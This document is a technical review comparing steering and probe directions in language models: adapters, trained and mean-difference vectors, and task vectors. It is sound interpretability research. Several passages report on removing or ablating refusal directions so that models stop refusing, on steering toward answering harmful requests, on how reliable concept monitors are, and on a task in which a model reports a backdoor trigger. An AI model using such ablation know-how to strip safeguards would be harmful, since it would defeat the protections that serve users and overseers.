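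Ridge regression sets the weights βᵢ, and γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. M is the matrix of averaged gradient products. It starts as the identity, so the first of at most ten rounds uses ordinary distance. In later rounds, two activations count as close if they differ only along directions that barely change the prediction.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the method after finding that the weights of trained networks emphasise roughly the directions that this average of gradient products picks out. The probe therefore reproduces a regularity of gradient descent, but for predicting a label instead of writing an answer. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the method is especially useful when the label depends on several directions, or non-linearly on one. If there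 are several, however, the probe direction (the leading eigenvector of M) is only one of them, and a cosine with it misses any agreement with the others.

Hsu and colleagues compared the probe directions with two adapters. One is rank-one LoRA on the last MLP matrix of every block, and the other is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which edits activations instead of weights. At rank one, ReFT adds a learned output vector to the residual stream after each block, with a strength that depends on the activation there. It reads the activation with a separate input vector, whereas the variant ReFT-r1 uses one vector to read and to write.

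Their own method, contextual steering, has essentially the same form as rank-one ReFT:

h′ = h + (cᵀ[h, 1]) d

Here, the output direction d instead stays fixed at the probe direction, and training adjusts only c, which sets the strength. One can then test how much the output direction matters by replacing d with any other vector and retraining c.

### The angles

Hsu and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine over blocks. The table gives the range of these averages across the eleven tasks, next to the average expected for random vectors at each model's width.

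| Model | Width | Blocks | Chance | Probe and LoRA | Probe and ReFT | LoRA and ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 0.018 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 0.013 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.012 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 80 | 0.009 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01–0.10 |

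Most of the cosines between the adapter and probe directions are at or near chance. Across four models and eleven tasks, the cosine between LoRA and the probe is no more than 0.01 above chance in 31 of 44 comparisons, when both values are rounded to two decimals. The same is true of ReFT and the probe in 43 of 44.

The clearest exception is ornate vocabulary, where the cosine between probe and LoRA is 0.04 or 0.05, about three to five times chance. This cosine also varies a lot between blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B its mean and standard deviation are both 0.04, so at least one block must have a cosine of about 0.08. For sentiment, the cosine is 0.03 to 0.04 in every model, two to three times chance, and for C++ it is similar in the three Llama models.

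These excesses are too large to be sampling noise. If the directions were random, an average over the 80 blocks of Llama-3.1-70B would almost always fall between 0.007 and 0.011. The excesses could still come from the uneven spread of activations. Comparing directions from different tasks, such as the ornate-vocabulary probe and the C++ adapter, would test this, but Hsu and colleagues don't report those cosines.

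The LoRA and ReFT directions are closer to each other than to the probe's. Both adapters learn from the same ten examples with the same loss, and both write into the residual stream at the end of the block. Their highest average cosine, 0.19 for toxic requests in Qwen2.5-7B, is 14 times chance but still corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, and most of the other averages are around 0.1 or lower. Since two adapters trained on identical data point in mostly different directions, the difference between finding a direction by contrast and training one can't explain the whole gap between probe and adapter. The cosine between LoRA and ReFT is a more realistic standard for "the same direction" here than a cosine of 1.

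### Using the directions as detectors

A direction could be nearly perpendicular to the probe and still separate the two versions of a prompt. To test this, Hsu and colleagues projected each prompt's last-token activation onto the direction and fitted a ridge regression to predict the label from the resulting number. Guessing would score about 50%. The table gives first the accuracy averaged over all blocks and tasks, then the accuracy at the best block for each task.

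| Direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93 / 98 | 96 / 99 | 95 / 99 | 97 / 99 |
| LoRA output | 70 / 90 | 71 / 95 | 72 / 93 | 74 / 97 |
| ReFT output | 68 / 89 | 69 / 95 | 69 / 93 | 74 / 96 |
| Random (Gaussian) | 66 / 87 | 66 / 92 | 67 / 90 | 68 / 95 |

Averaged over blocks, the LoRA directions are only about 4–6 points better than random ones and more than 20 points worse than the probe. At the best block, the gap with the probe shrinks to 2–8 points.

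It may seem odd that a random direction detects anything. Let δ be the mean difference, as before, and let s be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an activation from its own class average. Along a random direction, the gap between the classes is about ‖δ‖/√d and the spread within each class is about s/√d. The dimension cancels, so a random direction doesn't get worse as the model gets wider. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the average accuracy over random directions is

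½ + (1/π) arctan(‖δ‖ / 2s)

An accuracy of 67% requires ‖δ‖ to be about 1.2 times s. That is plausible for these data, because the two versions of a prompt often differ in their last few words, just before the token the probe reads. In the summarisation task, for instance, one version ends in "Elaborate:" and the other "TL;DR:".

The same calculation explains most of the improvement at the best block. Trying one random direction per block and keeping the most accurate should give about 87% with 16 blocks, 90% with 28, 91% with 32 and 96% with 80. The observed scores were 87%, 92%, 90% and 95%, respectively. A best-block accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the concept.

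Hsu and colleagues conclude that directions learned by fine-tuning are unreliable as concept monitors. This is a sound practical warning, but the test favours the probe. They fitted the probe to labels of the kind used in the test and chose its settings to maximise the correlation between the projection and the label, whereas the adapters' training did not use these labels. The test also reads activations with the vector the adapter uses to write. In the previous section's terms, it treats a displacement as a probe, and even an ideal displacement can be a poor detector when activations vary a lot along it.

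In the task of refusing toxic requests, the training data pair toxic prompts with a refusal and harmless ones with an ordinary answer, so distinguishing the two kinds of prompt should help the adapter fit the data. Yet LoRA's output direction detects toxicity with only 55% to 60% accuracy, averaged over blocks. If the adapter does distinguish them, its input vector is the natural place to look for evidence of this. ReFT's input vector multiplies the residual stream directly, so one could run the same detection test on it without conversion.

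### Steering with random directions

Hsu and colleagues then replaced the probe direction in contextual steering with a fixed random vector at each block and trained only the vector c, which sets the strength. The next table shows the gain in score over the unsteered model, in percentage points averaged over the four models. The second column repeats the cosines between the probe and LoRA directions.

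| Task | Cosine, probe and LoRA | LoRA | Probe direction, learned strength | Random direction, learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate vocabulary | 0.04–0.05 | +30 | +70 | +7 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.03–0.04 | +76 | +77 | +37 |
| C++ | 0.02–0.04 | +63 | +62 | +62 |
| Chinese and French | 0.01–0.03 | +70 | +47 | +56 |
| Correct answers | 0.01–0.03 | +60 | +57 | +56 |
| Following instructions | 0.01–0.03 | +15 | +22 | +2 |
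| Answering harmful requests | 0.01–0.03 | −8 | +72 | +27 |
| Step-by-step maths | 0.01–0.02 | +53 | +52 | +50 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.01–0.02 | +92 | +89 | +90 |
| First-person summary | 0.01–0.02 | +14 | +33 | +6 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 0.02 | +35 | +34 | +32 |

On six of the eleven tasks, a random direction steers about as well as the probe direction. A direction that changes only the first coordinate of the residual stream also does about as well, except on C++, where it does somewhat worse. When the steering strength was fixed, however, random directions raised the average score over all tasks by only 0 to 13 points, depending on the model.

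The gradient formulas for rank-one adapters explain how this can work. If gₜ is the gradient of the loss at token t, adding a small amount αₜ of the direction d at each token changes the loss by approximately

α₁ dᵀg₁ + α₂ dᵀg₂ + … + α_T dᵀg_T

For a random d, the numbers dᵀgₜ are small and have mixed signs, so many of them cancel if the strength is fixed. If the strength can depend on the activation, training can give it the opposite sign to dᵀgₜ, and then every term lowers the loss. Each block has its own direction and its own c, so training can do this separately in each of a model's 16 to 80 blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B the vectors c contain about 100,000 learned numbers in total, and the information about the task is in those numbers because d contains none.

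This dependence on the activation seems to matter more than the direction. When Hsu and colleagues kept the probe directions but trained one constant strength per block, using the same data and loss, average accuracy was 36% to 54%. Random directions with activation-dependent strengths reached 47% to 72%. Using a grid search to find the best single constant for the probe directions gave 51% to 74%, so the trained constants did poorly partly because of how they were trained.

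The choice of direction still affects the side effects of steering. Steering towards step-by-step maths along a random Gaussian direction lowered the average score across all eleven tasks by 11 to 13 points, while the probe direction's effect ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 7. A likely reason is that a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B captures only about 1.3% of the gradient's length on average, so it needs a much larger push for the same first-order effect. However, the probe direction did worse when steering towards refusal in Llama-3.1-70B, where it lost 30 points and the random direction lost 10.

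Interpreting an adapter's output direction b is therefore risky. An adapter that makes a model write C++ need not contain a "C++ direction", because a frozen random b would have had the same effect with a suitable input vector a. If b resembles a known concept, that resemblance is a fact about this particular b, and separate evidence is needed to show that it contributes to the effect. A good control would be to freeze b at a random value, train only a, and check how much performance drops.

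The random-direction results also show which of the angles are worth interpreting. On the six tasks where almost any direction works, the probe and the adapter can both succeed without agreeing, so a low cosine is unsurprising. The output direction matters on the other five, but LoRA fails on harmful requests, is much weaker than the probe direction on ornate vocabulary and summaries, and gains somewhat less on following instructions, where the starting score is high. Film reviews are the cleanest comparison, because LoRA and the probe direction work equally well and a random direction achieves only half as much. The cosine on that task is 0.03 to 0.04, which is above chance but means that only about 0.1% of each vector's squared length lies along the other. Two nearly perpendicular sets of directions therefore produced the same behaviour on a task where the direction clearly matters.

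### How far the angles can be trusted

Ten examples are very few for training an adapter. Hsu and colleagues used an effective batch size of ten and at most eight passes through the data, so each adapter received at most eight updates. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which could come even earlier. They note that LoRA and ReFT directions are more aligned at the final checkpoints than at the ones they report. The angles therefore kept changing after the reported checkpoints, and the reported values may reflect early training more than where the directions would eventually settle.

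LoRA's average accuracy also rose with more data, from 57–76% across the four models with ten examples to 76–90% with 100. With 100 examples, it was close to contextual steering in two models and better in the other two. The angles come only from the ten-example adapters. Measuring them again at 100 examples would take little work and would show whether better adapters move towards or away from the probe direction.

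The probe and the adapter also learn from different data, and the difference is extreme for harmful requests. The probe learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the adapter trains on harmful prompts paired with only the opening of a compliant answer. LoRA scored 1% or 2% on this task, lower than the unsteered model in three of the four cases and equal to it in the fourth. It also lost 75 to 97 points on ordinary instruction-following. It probably learned to write the opening and stop, whatever the request. Because the adapter didn't produce the behaviour, the angle between it and the probe direction can't show how two methods represent that behaviour.

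Training the adapters in all blocks together also complicates the comparison. Each probe direction comes from one block on its own, but the adapters share a single loss, so a block's output vector may be meaningful only in combination with what the other blocks write. Some blocks may contribute almost nothing, and their vectors would then be mostly due to chance in training. An average over blocks gives these vectors the same weight as those from blocks that contribute more. An adapter at a single block would avoid this problem, but it might steer less well.

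The paper reports angles for only one type of probe. Contextual steering worked nearly as well with mean-difference vectors (59% to 87% on average) and logistic-regression weights (59% to 84%) as with the Recursive Feature Machine (59% to 88%). A probe direction can be far from the mean difference, so the low cosines don't imply that adapters are equally far from mean-difference vectors.

### Directions that detect a behaviour but don't control it

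Hsu and colleagues found adapter directions that steer well but detect poorly. Liu and Sreedhar found the reverse with probe directions in a reasoning model. In their 2026 workshop paper, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, they tried to control cognitive biases such as neglect of base rates, and measured how often a model gave the tempting wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the probe direction at strengths from −5 to +5 steadily lowered this rate from 69% to 31%, without any incoherent output. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same architecture trained to reason at length before answering, the same procedure made the rate fluctuate by only a few points with no consistent trend, even at the layer where the probe worked best. A linear probe could still detect the bias distinction in that model's activations.

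The same kind of direction, with the same detection ability, gave control in one model but not in the other. The added vector may have been too weak for the second model. In a follow-up test, it hardly changed that model's predictions on the prompt, and Liu and Sreedhar say that a better-calibrated strength might work. Alternatively, the model may have time to correct itself during its long reasoning.

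Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions, including mean differences and probe weights, on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Weak steering can't explain this result, because steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. The same code did work for a refusal direction. Correct medical answers may be harder to induce than refusals, since a single direction is unlikely to correct many different reasoning errors.

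Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no relationship between probe accuracy and steering effect across four types of misleading cue, although four points are too few to rule one out. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the same pattern as the adapters for function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations while it performs a task. These vectors often steered the model successfully even when applying its output matrix to the activations did not recover the right answer at any layer. A non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases tested, so some of the apparent detection failures came from the choice of detector.

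## Trained bias vectors against mean-difference vectors

The adapters of Hsu and colleagues could vary in strength from token to token, but trained bias vectors and mean-difference vectors are both fixed. If the two vectors have the same length and are added at the same place in the model, any difference in their effects must come from their directions.

### Acknowledging a hint in the chain of thought

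Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." Models often pick the hinted option without mentioning the hint. The researchers used a judge model to check whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and measured the effect of steering as the change in the share of responses that mentioned it.

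For each setting they built two mean-difference vectors and two trained ones:

- The contrastive vector compares the model's own answers that acknowledge the hint with those that don't. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, there were 171 and 112 of these.
- The synthetic vector compares templated answers that acknowledge or ignore the hint, with 260 to 290 of each.
- The specific trained vector makes answers that acknowledge the given hint more probable.
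- The generic trained vector makes one fixed text more probable, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem. This text names no particular hint.

They rescaled each vector to length 5 and added it at every generated token, at the layer where a probe best predicted acknowledgment. The table lists the cosines between the four vectors for GPQA with the Stanford hint.

| Pair | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
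|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Specific and generic | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Contrastive and specific | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive and generic | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Synthetic and specific | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic and generic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained vectors are about as close to the mean differences as random vectors would be. The twelve cosines in the last four rows have a root mean square of 0.021, compared with about 0.017 for random vectors of the same widths.

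Yet on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where steering worked best, all four vectors raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of acknowledgment by similar amounts, from 24 to 28 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not imply a shared direction.

This inference has a gap, because the angles and the clear effect come from different experiments. The angles are for GPQA, where the contrastive vector changed acknowledgment in Gemma-3 12B by 6 points, with a 90% interval of ±9. In the two smaller models the changes were 2 and 5 points, and the same formula gives intervals of about ±7. So none of the three contrastive vectors in the table had a clear effect on the questions it came from. Two vectors with almost no effect will have similar effects whatever the angle between them. The effect on MMLU is clear, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report the angles between the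 four MMLU vectors, which come from layer 10 instead of layer 15.

Their transfer results fill part of this gap. The contrastive vectors from GPQA and MMLU have a cosine of 0.78 in Gemma-3 12B. When they moved contrastive vectors between datasets, the effect had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the target dataset's own vector, though shared noise inflates this figure somewhat. The GPQA contrastive vector therefore probably works on MMLU. But they report transfer only for contrastive vectors, so nobody knows whether the trained GPQA vectors also work on MMLU.

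A more basic worry is that the direction may not matter much here. The four constructions had nearly the same effect on MMLU. A contrastive vector from a third dataset, BBH, also transferred to MMLU, although its cosine with the MMLU vector is only 0.04. The contrastive vector's effect was 28, 26 and 28 points at lengths 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so tripling the length did not increase the effect.

A contrastive vector of length 5 that has a cosine of 0.03 with a trained vector moves the activation by only 0.15 along the trained direction, far less than the smallest push tested. If both vectors work by moving the activation along that direction, a push of 0.15 must be enough to change the behaviour. Otherwise, the behaviour responds to several directions or to almost any disturbance.

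A ceiling effect could explain the flat response to steering strength, since 62% of the MMLU answers already acknowledged the hint without steering, and steering raised this to 89%. Steering added an acknowledgment to 29% of answers and removed one from only 3%, whereas a random disturbance might be expected to do some of both. But Nguyen and colleagues don't report a control run with a random vector of length 5. They also don't report how long the activations are at these layers, so it is hard to tell whether 5 is large or small by comparison.

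The trained vectors may not have converged either, because training ran for at most 20 iterations with one example at a time. If each iteration was a single update, each vector was trained on at most 20 of the roughly 283 target answers. Longer training might increase or decrease a vector's angle with the mean difference.

In Gemma-3 12B, the two mean-difference vectors agree closely with each other and the two trained vectors agree moderately, but neither mean-difference vector agrees with either trained vector, as one would expect if the method determines the direction. In Qwen-3.5 9B, however, the two mean-difference vectors are also perpendicular to each other. Both were computed with the same kind of subtraction at the same layer, so changing the source of the answers was enough to change the direction completely.

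*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sharper example of how much the data matter. Mean-difference directions for refusal computed from many small random subsets of the same data had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full set. But directions from two different contrasts, both meant to capture refusal, had a cosine of only about 0.10.

Different extraction methods can produce very similar directions from the same data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared mean-difference vectors with the weights of logistic-regression probes. The average cosine over layers was between 0.94 and 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen. Penalties on the probes' weights may explain part of this agreement, but it is still far closer than any agreement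 between trained vectors and mean-difference vectors.

### Refusal directions found by gradient descent

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal direction in each of seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared it with the mean-difference vector between harmful and harmless prompts at the same layer, and gave both vectors the same length when adding them to the model's activations.

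Their training loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

- An addition term rewards a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when researchers add it to the activations.
- An ablation term rewards a direction whose removal from the activations stops the model from refusing.
- A retain term penalises a direction whose removal changes the model's answers to harmless requests. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the removal.

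The two directions controlled refusal about equally well under directional ablation. When added to the activations to induce refusal, the trained direction did slightly better in most models.

The two directions differed most clearly in the side effects of removing them. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing the mean-difference direction lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, with an average of 5.6 over the seven models. Removing the trained direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points, with an average of 3.1. The drop was smaller for the trained direction in every model, although by only 0.3 points in Qwen2.5-3B. On three other benchmarks, removing the trained direction also had smaller side effects in most cases, but removing either direction usually changed scores by less than 2 points.

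The retain term probably accounts for much of this. When Wollschläger and colleagues gradually increased its weight in Qwen2.5-3B, side effects shrank with little loss of control over refusal, until the weight became too high and the direction stopped working. A mean difference has no such setting, so removing it will do damage if any part of it also matters for answering trivia questions. The advantage comes from including the unwanted effects in the loss, rather than from gradient descent as such. A mean difference from better-matched prompts might close part of the gap.

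The match in effects is less surprising because the target texts for the addition and ablation terms came from the same models, steered with the mean-difference direction. Training therefore rewarded the trained direction for reproducing that direction's effects. Wollschläger and colleagues say that other sources of targets would work as well, but acknowledge that using the same targets for all their directions may limit how distinct the directions can be.

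They don't report the angle between the freely trained direction and the mean difference. There is a reason to expect it to be smaller than in the experiments on hints, and it comes from the ablation term. Removing a unit vector r from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (rᵀh) r

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to r is

−(rᵀh) g − (rᵀg) h

summed over tokens. The gradient for a bias vector contains only g. Here there is also a multiple of h itself, so the activations enter the trained direction directly. Since the mean difference consists of nothing but activations, this gives training a route towards it that a bias vector lacks. How far training goes along that route is an empirical question.

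Some evidence suggests that gradients for refusal aren't perpendicular to the mean difference. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) looked at how gradient updates for different target answers change activations. The main axis of these changes was moderately aligned with the mean-difference refusal direction. Along this axis, the average change for refusals had the opposite sign from the averages for compliant answers and for random English text. Developers train chat models to refuse, so later layers are likely to respond to the same direction that separates the prompts, but this is much less likely for acknowledging a professor's hint.

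#### Perpendicular directions that both work

Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction constrained to be exactly perpendicular to the mean difference, then followed both directions through the layers of Gemma 2 2B. Removing either one weakened the other in the activations of later layers. The two directions don't overlap at any single layer, but the layers in between turn some of one into the other. This is another way for perpendicular vectors to have the same effect, besides the inert components that the null-space argument describes.

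They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. Training with an extra loss term to encourage this independence still found several directions that controlled refusal much better than random vectors. Each was nearly independent of the mean difference and of the directions found before it, though later directions were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing any one, which suggests that they don't all act through the same mechanism.

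They also looked for whole regions of effective directions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the basis vectors bᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Training adjusted the basis so that the basis vectors and random combinations of them all met the refusal criteria. Wollschläger and colleagues then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although the weakest directions got worse as the dimension increased. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

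So these models have more than one refusal direction. Two basis vectors of a cone have a cosine of exactly 0, and both control refusal. But the cones were found by searching for such regions, so they show that many directions work, not that ordinary training or safety fine-tuning would lead to a random one.

The cones also don't explain cosines as low as those Nguyen and colleagues report. Two directions drawn at random from a cone have an average cosine of about 0.70 in five dimensions and 0.81 in two, because all their coefficients are positive. If a trained vector and a mean difference were both typical members of one such cone, their cosine would be large. Cosines near zero in every comparison need another explanation, such as large components that later layers ignore, or a set of effective directions with many more than five dimensions.

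### Task vectors from labels and from examples

A model can often do a new task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A task vector makes the model do the task without the examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared trained task vectors with two extracted kinds on seven tasks. Three were simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's antonym, and four were text classification tasks.

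The trained vector θ is an ordinary bias vector. Gradient descent adjusts it to make the correct label more probable on prompts without examples. The extracted vectors come from prompts with eight examples. What the paper calls the vanilla task vector is

θ = h_examples − h

where h is the last token's activation on the current question, and h_examples is the last token's activation on a different question with examples in front of it. A function vector instead sums the average outputs of 100 selected attention heads at the last token, over many prompts with examples.

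The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, averaged over the tasks. With eight examples in the prompt and no vector, the model scored slightly below 80%.

| Where the vectors enter | Vanilla | Function vector | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 38% | 37% | 83% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2% | 3% | 78% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18% | 32% | 86% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19% | 6% | 82% |
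| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18% | 0.4% | 51% |
| Last token, layer 16, with examples in the prompt | 56% | 75% | 85% |

The trained vector outperforms both extracted vectors in every comparison, often by a wide margin. It also improves on the eight examples, while both extracted vectors make the model worse when the prompt already contains those examples. Yang and colleagues also tested each layer separately at the last token. The trained vector did better at every layer, with the largest gap in late layers.

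Neither extracted vector is a mean difference in the usual sense, though, and the vanilla one isn't even a fixed vector. Adding it to the activation gives

h + θ = h + (h_examples − h) = h_examples

This replaces the last token's activation with one from a different question, which erases whatever the model had already computed there about the current question. In an early layer this does little harm, because later layers can recover the information from the other tokens. In a late layer too few layers remain for this, which probably explains some of the drop with depth. Replacing five tokens can overwrite much of the question. A proper mean-difference vector, averaged over many questions with and without examples, would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't test one.

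The trained vector also had more information. For the antonym task, training used 240 labelled examples and another 160 to choose the best version, compared with eight examples in a prompt. Each row of the table also uses a new vector, trained for that position and layer. The results therefore show that training can find a vector that works at the fourth token, but they don't show that one vector works anywhere.

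The trained vector works partly by supplying the list of allowed answers. Yang and colleagues took the vector for SNLI, where the answers are "true", "maybe" and "false", and applied it to the other tasks. It scored at most 1.3% on five of them, but 46% on RTE, where the answers are "true" and "false". Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the vector may have transferred only the answer words. A trained vector can therefore score highly while its direction mostly reflects the output format, whereas there is no reason to expect a mean difference for the same task to favour the format.

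They also compared a trained vector at the first layer with a rank-one adapter on the same layer's attention output matrix, using both to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The vector reached 92.9% accuracy, while the adapter reached 91.6% with twice as many trained parameters. The adapter's strength can vary from token to token, but this brought no benefit, at least on this task.

#### How a trained vector reaches the output

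Yang and colleagues traced how a trained vector θ affects the model after it is added. An attention head reads activations through a value matrix W_V and writes to the residual stream through an output matrix W_O, so adding θ at the last token adds a multiple of W_O W_V θ to the head's output there. Yang and colleagues summed these products over all heads after the injection layer, rescaled the sum to the length of θ, and added it in place of θ. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered much of the accuracy gain from θ. It also worked in four of the seven other models.

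Switching off heads gave more consistent results. They estimated how strongly each head's output affected the probability of the correct label and switched off the top 10%. In all eight models, this hurt accuracy far more than switching off a random 10%.

How a trained vector affects predictions depends on the layer where it is added. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added at layer 8 changes the predictions gradually over several layers, and the closest words in the model's vocabulary are unrelated to the task. At layer 24 the effect is immediate, and the closest words include the task's labels. The change happens between layers 18 and 20, where activations on prompts with examples also start to point towards the labels, so the trained vectors seem to follow the timing of in-context learning. These analyses cover only the trained vectors, so they can't show whether the extracted vectors fail because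 they work through a different mechanism or because they use the same one less effectively.

To describe the whole path, Yang and colleagues fitted a matrix W that maps a vector at one layer to the change it causes at the final layer. They split it into a rotation Q and a stretch Σ:

W = QΣ

For early layers, the rotation changed the trained vector's direction a lot, and the words closest to the rotated vector did relate to the task. For late layers, the rotation had almost no effect, and most of the change came from the stretch.

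This decomposition has a consequence for angles that isn't in the paper. A rotation preserves cosines, so if two vectors are perpendicular at the input, Q alone leaves them perpendicular at the output. They can cause the same change there only if Σ shrinks some directions much more than others, or if the linear description is inaccurate. Someone with a trained vector u and a mean difference v could compare Wu with Wv to check whether the later layers make their directions more similar.

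W has nearly 17 million entries in Llama-3.1-8B, but the task supplies at most 1,000 prompts to fit it. The paper's error bound assumes that the number of noisy test vectors is well above the model's width of 4,096. Unless the researchers drew fresh noise many times per prompt, W is reliable mainly near the trained vector and may not be reliable for a mean-difference vector nearly perpendicular to that vector.

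### When training gives a better vector

Training helps most where the activations don't yet contain the behaviour. At the fourth token of a question, the examples' activations contain almost nothing useful to extract, but gradient descent can still find a vector that later attention heads will carry to the answer. Training also helps when the goal can't be expressed as a contrast, such as leaving harmless answers unchanged. On MMLU, training did no better than a mean-difference vector computed from templated answers, which required no gradients.

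The advantage can also depend on the model. Winninger (2026) repeated the refusal comparison on newer models in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. Single trained and mean-difference directions had similar effects in three Qwen models, but the trained direction had a stronger effect in Qwen3 8B.

There is less evidence about angles than about effects. The refusal experiments show that two perpendicular directions can both control one behaviour in one model, but the researchers forced those directions to be perpendicular. The experiments on hints measured angles between unconstrained vectors, but those vectors had no clear effect in that setting. Yang and colleagues give no cosines between trained and extracted vectors. Freely trained vectors and mean differences can probably match in effect while being nearly perpendicular, since Nguyen and colleagues found no overlap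 in any of three models and the MMLU effects are so similar. A direct test would need only the six cosines between the four MMLU vectors at layer 10 of Gemma-3 12B and one more steering run with a random vector of the same length.

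## How far directions from the same kind of method agree

Nguyen and colleagues found that their trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to their mean-difference vectors. This is evidence of a difference between the methods only if each method produces a similar vector when rerun. If two training runs produce nearly perpendicular vectors, no extracted vector can closely match both.

The limit this sets is easy to calculate. Suppose every run of method A returns a + e, where a is the same each time and the error e changes from run to run. Runs of method B return b + f in the same way. In thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to a and b. Two runs of A then have a cosine of about

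r_A = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e‖²)

and r_B depends on b and f in the same way. The cosine between a run of A and a run of B is about

√(r_A r_B) × cos(a, b)

Even if a and b point in the same direction, the expected cosine between their estimates is only √(r_A r_B). If r_A = 0.1 and r_B = 0.9, it is 0.3. This relation goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on noisy measurements. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, apply it to steering directions and call the result an attenuation reference.

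### Vectors trained for out-of-context reasoning

Wang, Engels and colleagues trained the same steering vector with five different random seeds. They were studying out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses facts scattered across its training data to answer questions that the data doesn't cover. They gave Gemma 3 12B four tasks:

- In the functions task, the model learns to predict the outputs of a Python function that has a meaningless codename. It then has to describe the function.
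- In the locations task, it learns distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then has to name the hidden city.
- In the risk task, it learns to choose either the risky or the safe option every time, then has to describe its own attitude to risk.
- In the backdoor task, it learns to take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger, then has to report that it has such a trigger.

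An adapter on a single layer did at least as well as adapters on all layers, except on the backdoor task, where every method failed the final test. The vectors that these single-layer adapters add lie almost on one line. Bias vectors trained without an adapter did at least as well as the adapters on the other three tasks. The researchers tentatively suggest that the base model already represents the concept, and that both kinds of training find this existing vector.

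The functions and locations tasks allow a direct test because there is an obvious candidate for the existing vector. If "City 12345" is London, the candidate is the average activation on many uses of "London" minus the activation on the codename. Wang, Engels and colleagues call this the naive steering vector. In early layers it also works well on the test questions, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the naive ones. A vector trained for one function was no closer to the naive vector for that function than to the naive vectors for other functions.

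The two vectors may not come from the same point in the layer. The trained vector is added to the MLP's output, before Gemma 3's rescaling step, but the paper doesn't specify where the researchers read the activations for the naive vector. If they read them from the residual stream, the rescaling would lower the cosine, though probably not to near zero. Multiplying a typical vector's coordinates by positive factors whose standard deviation equals their mean gives a vector whose cosine with the original is about 0.71.

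The comparison between seeds doesn't have this problem, since all five vectors enter the model at the same point. Yet for a fixed function, the trained vectors also had "appreciably low" cosines with each other. So the low cosine with the naive vector isn't good evidence that training and subtraction find different things. The low cosines between seeds also mean that training doesn't simply recover one existing vector, as the researchers' explanation, read literally, would require.

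A weaker version of their explanation could still be right, because the seeds also set the starting points. Each vector started as a random vector of length 1, and the researchers used no weight decay, which would have gradually shrunk whatever training didn't reinforce. Suppose training added exactly the same vector m in every run. Two finished vectors would then have a cosine of about

‖m‖² / (1 + ‖m‖²)

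This is 0.2 if m has length 0.5, 0.5 if it has length 1, and 0.9 if it has length 3. The paper doesn't report how far the vectors moved, so some of the disagreement may be left over from the random starts. Subtracting each starting vector before computing the cosines would show whether it is. Starting every run from zero would work too, and the seeds would then affect only the order of the training examples.

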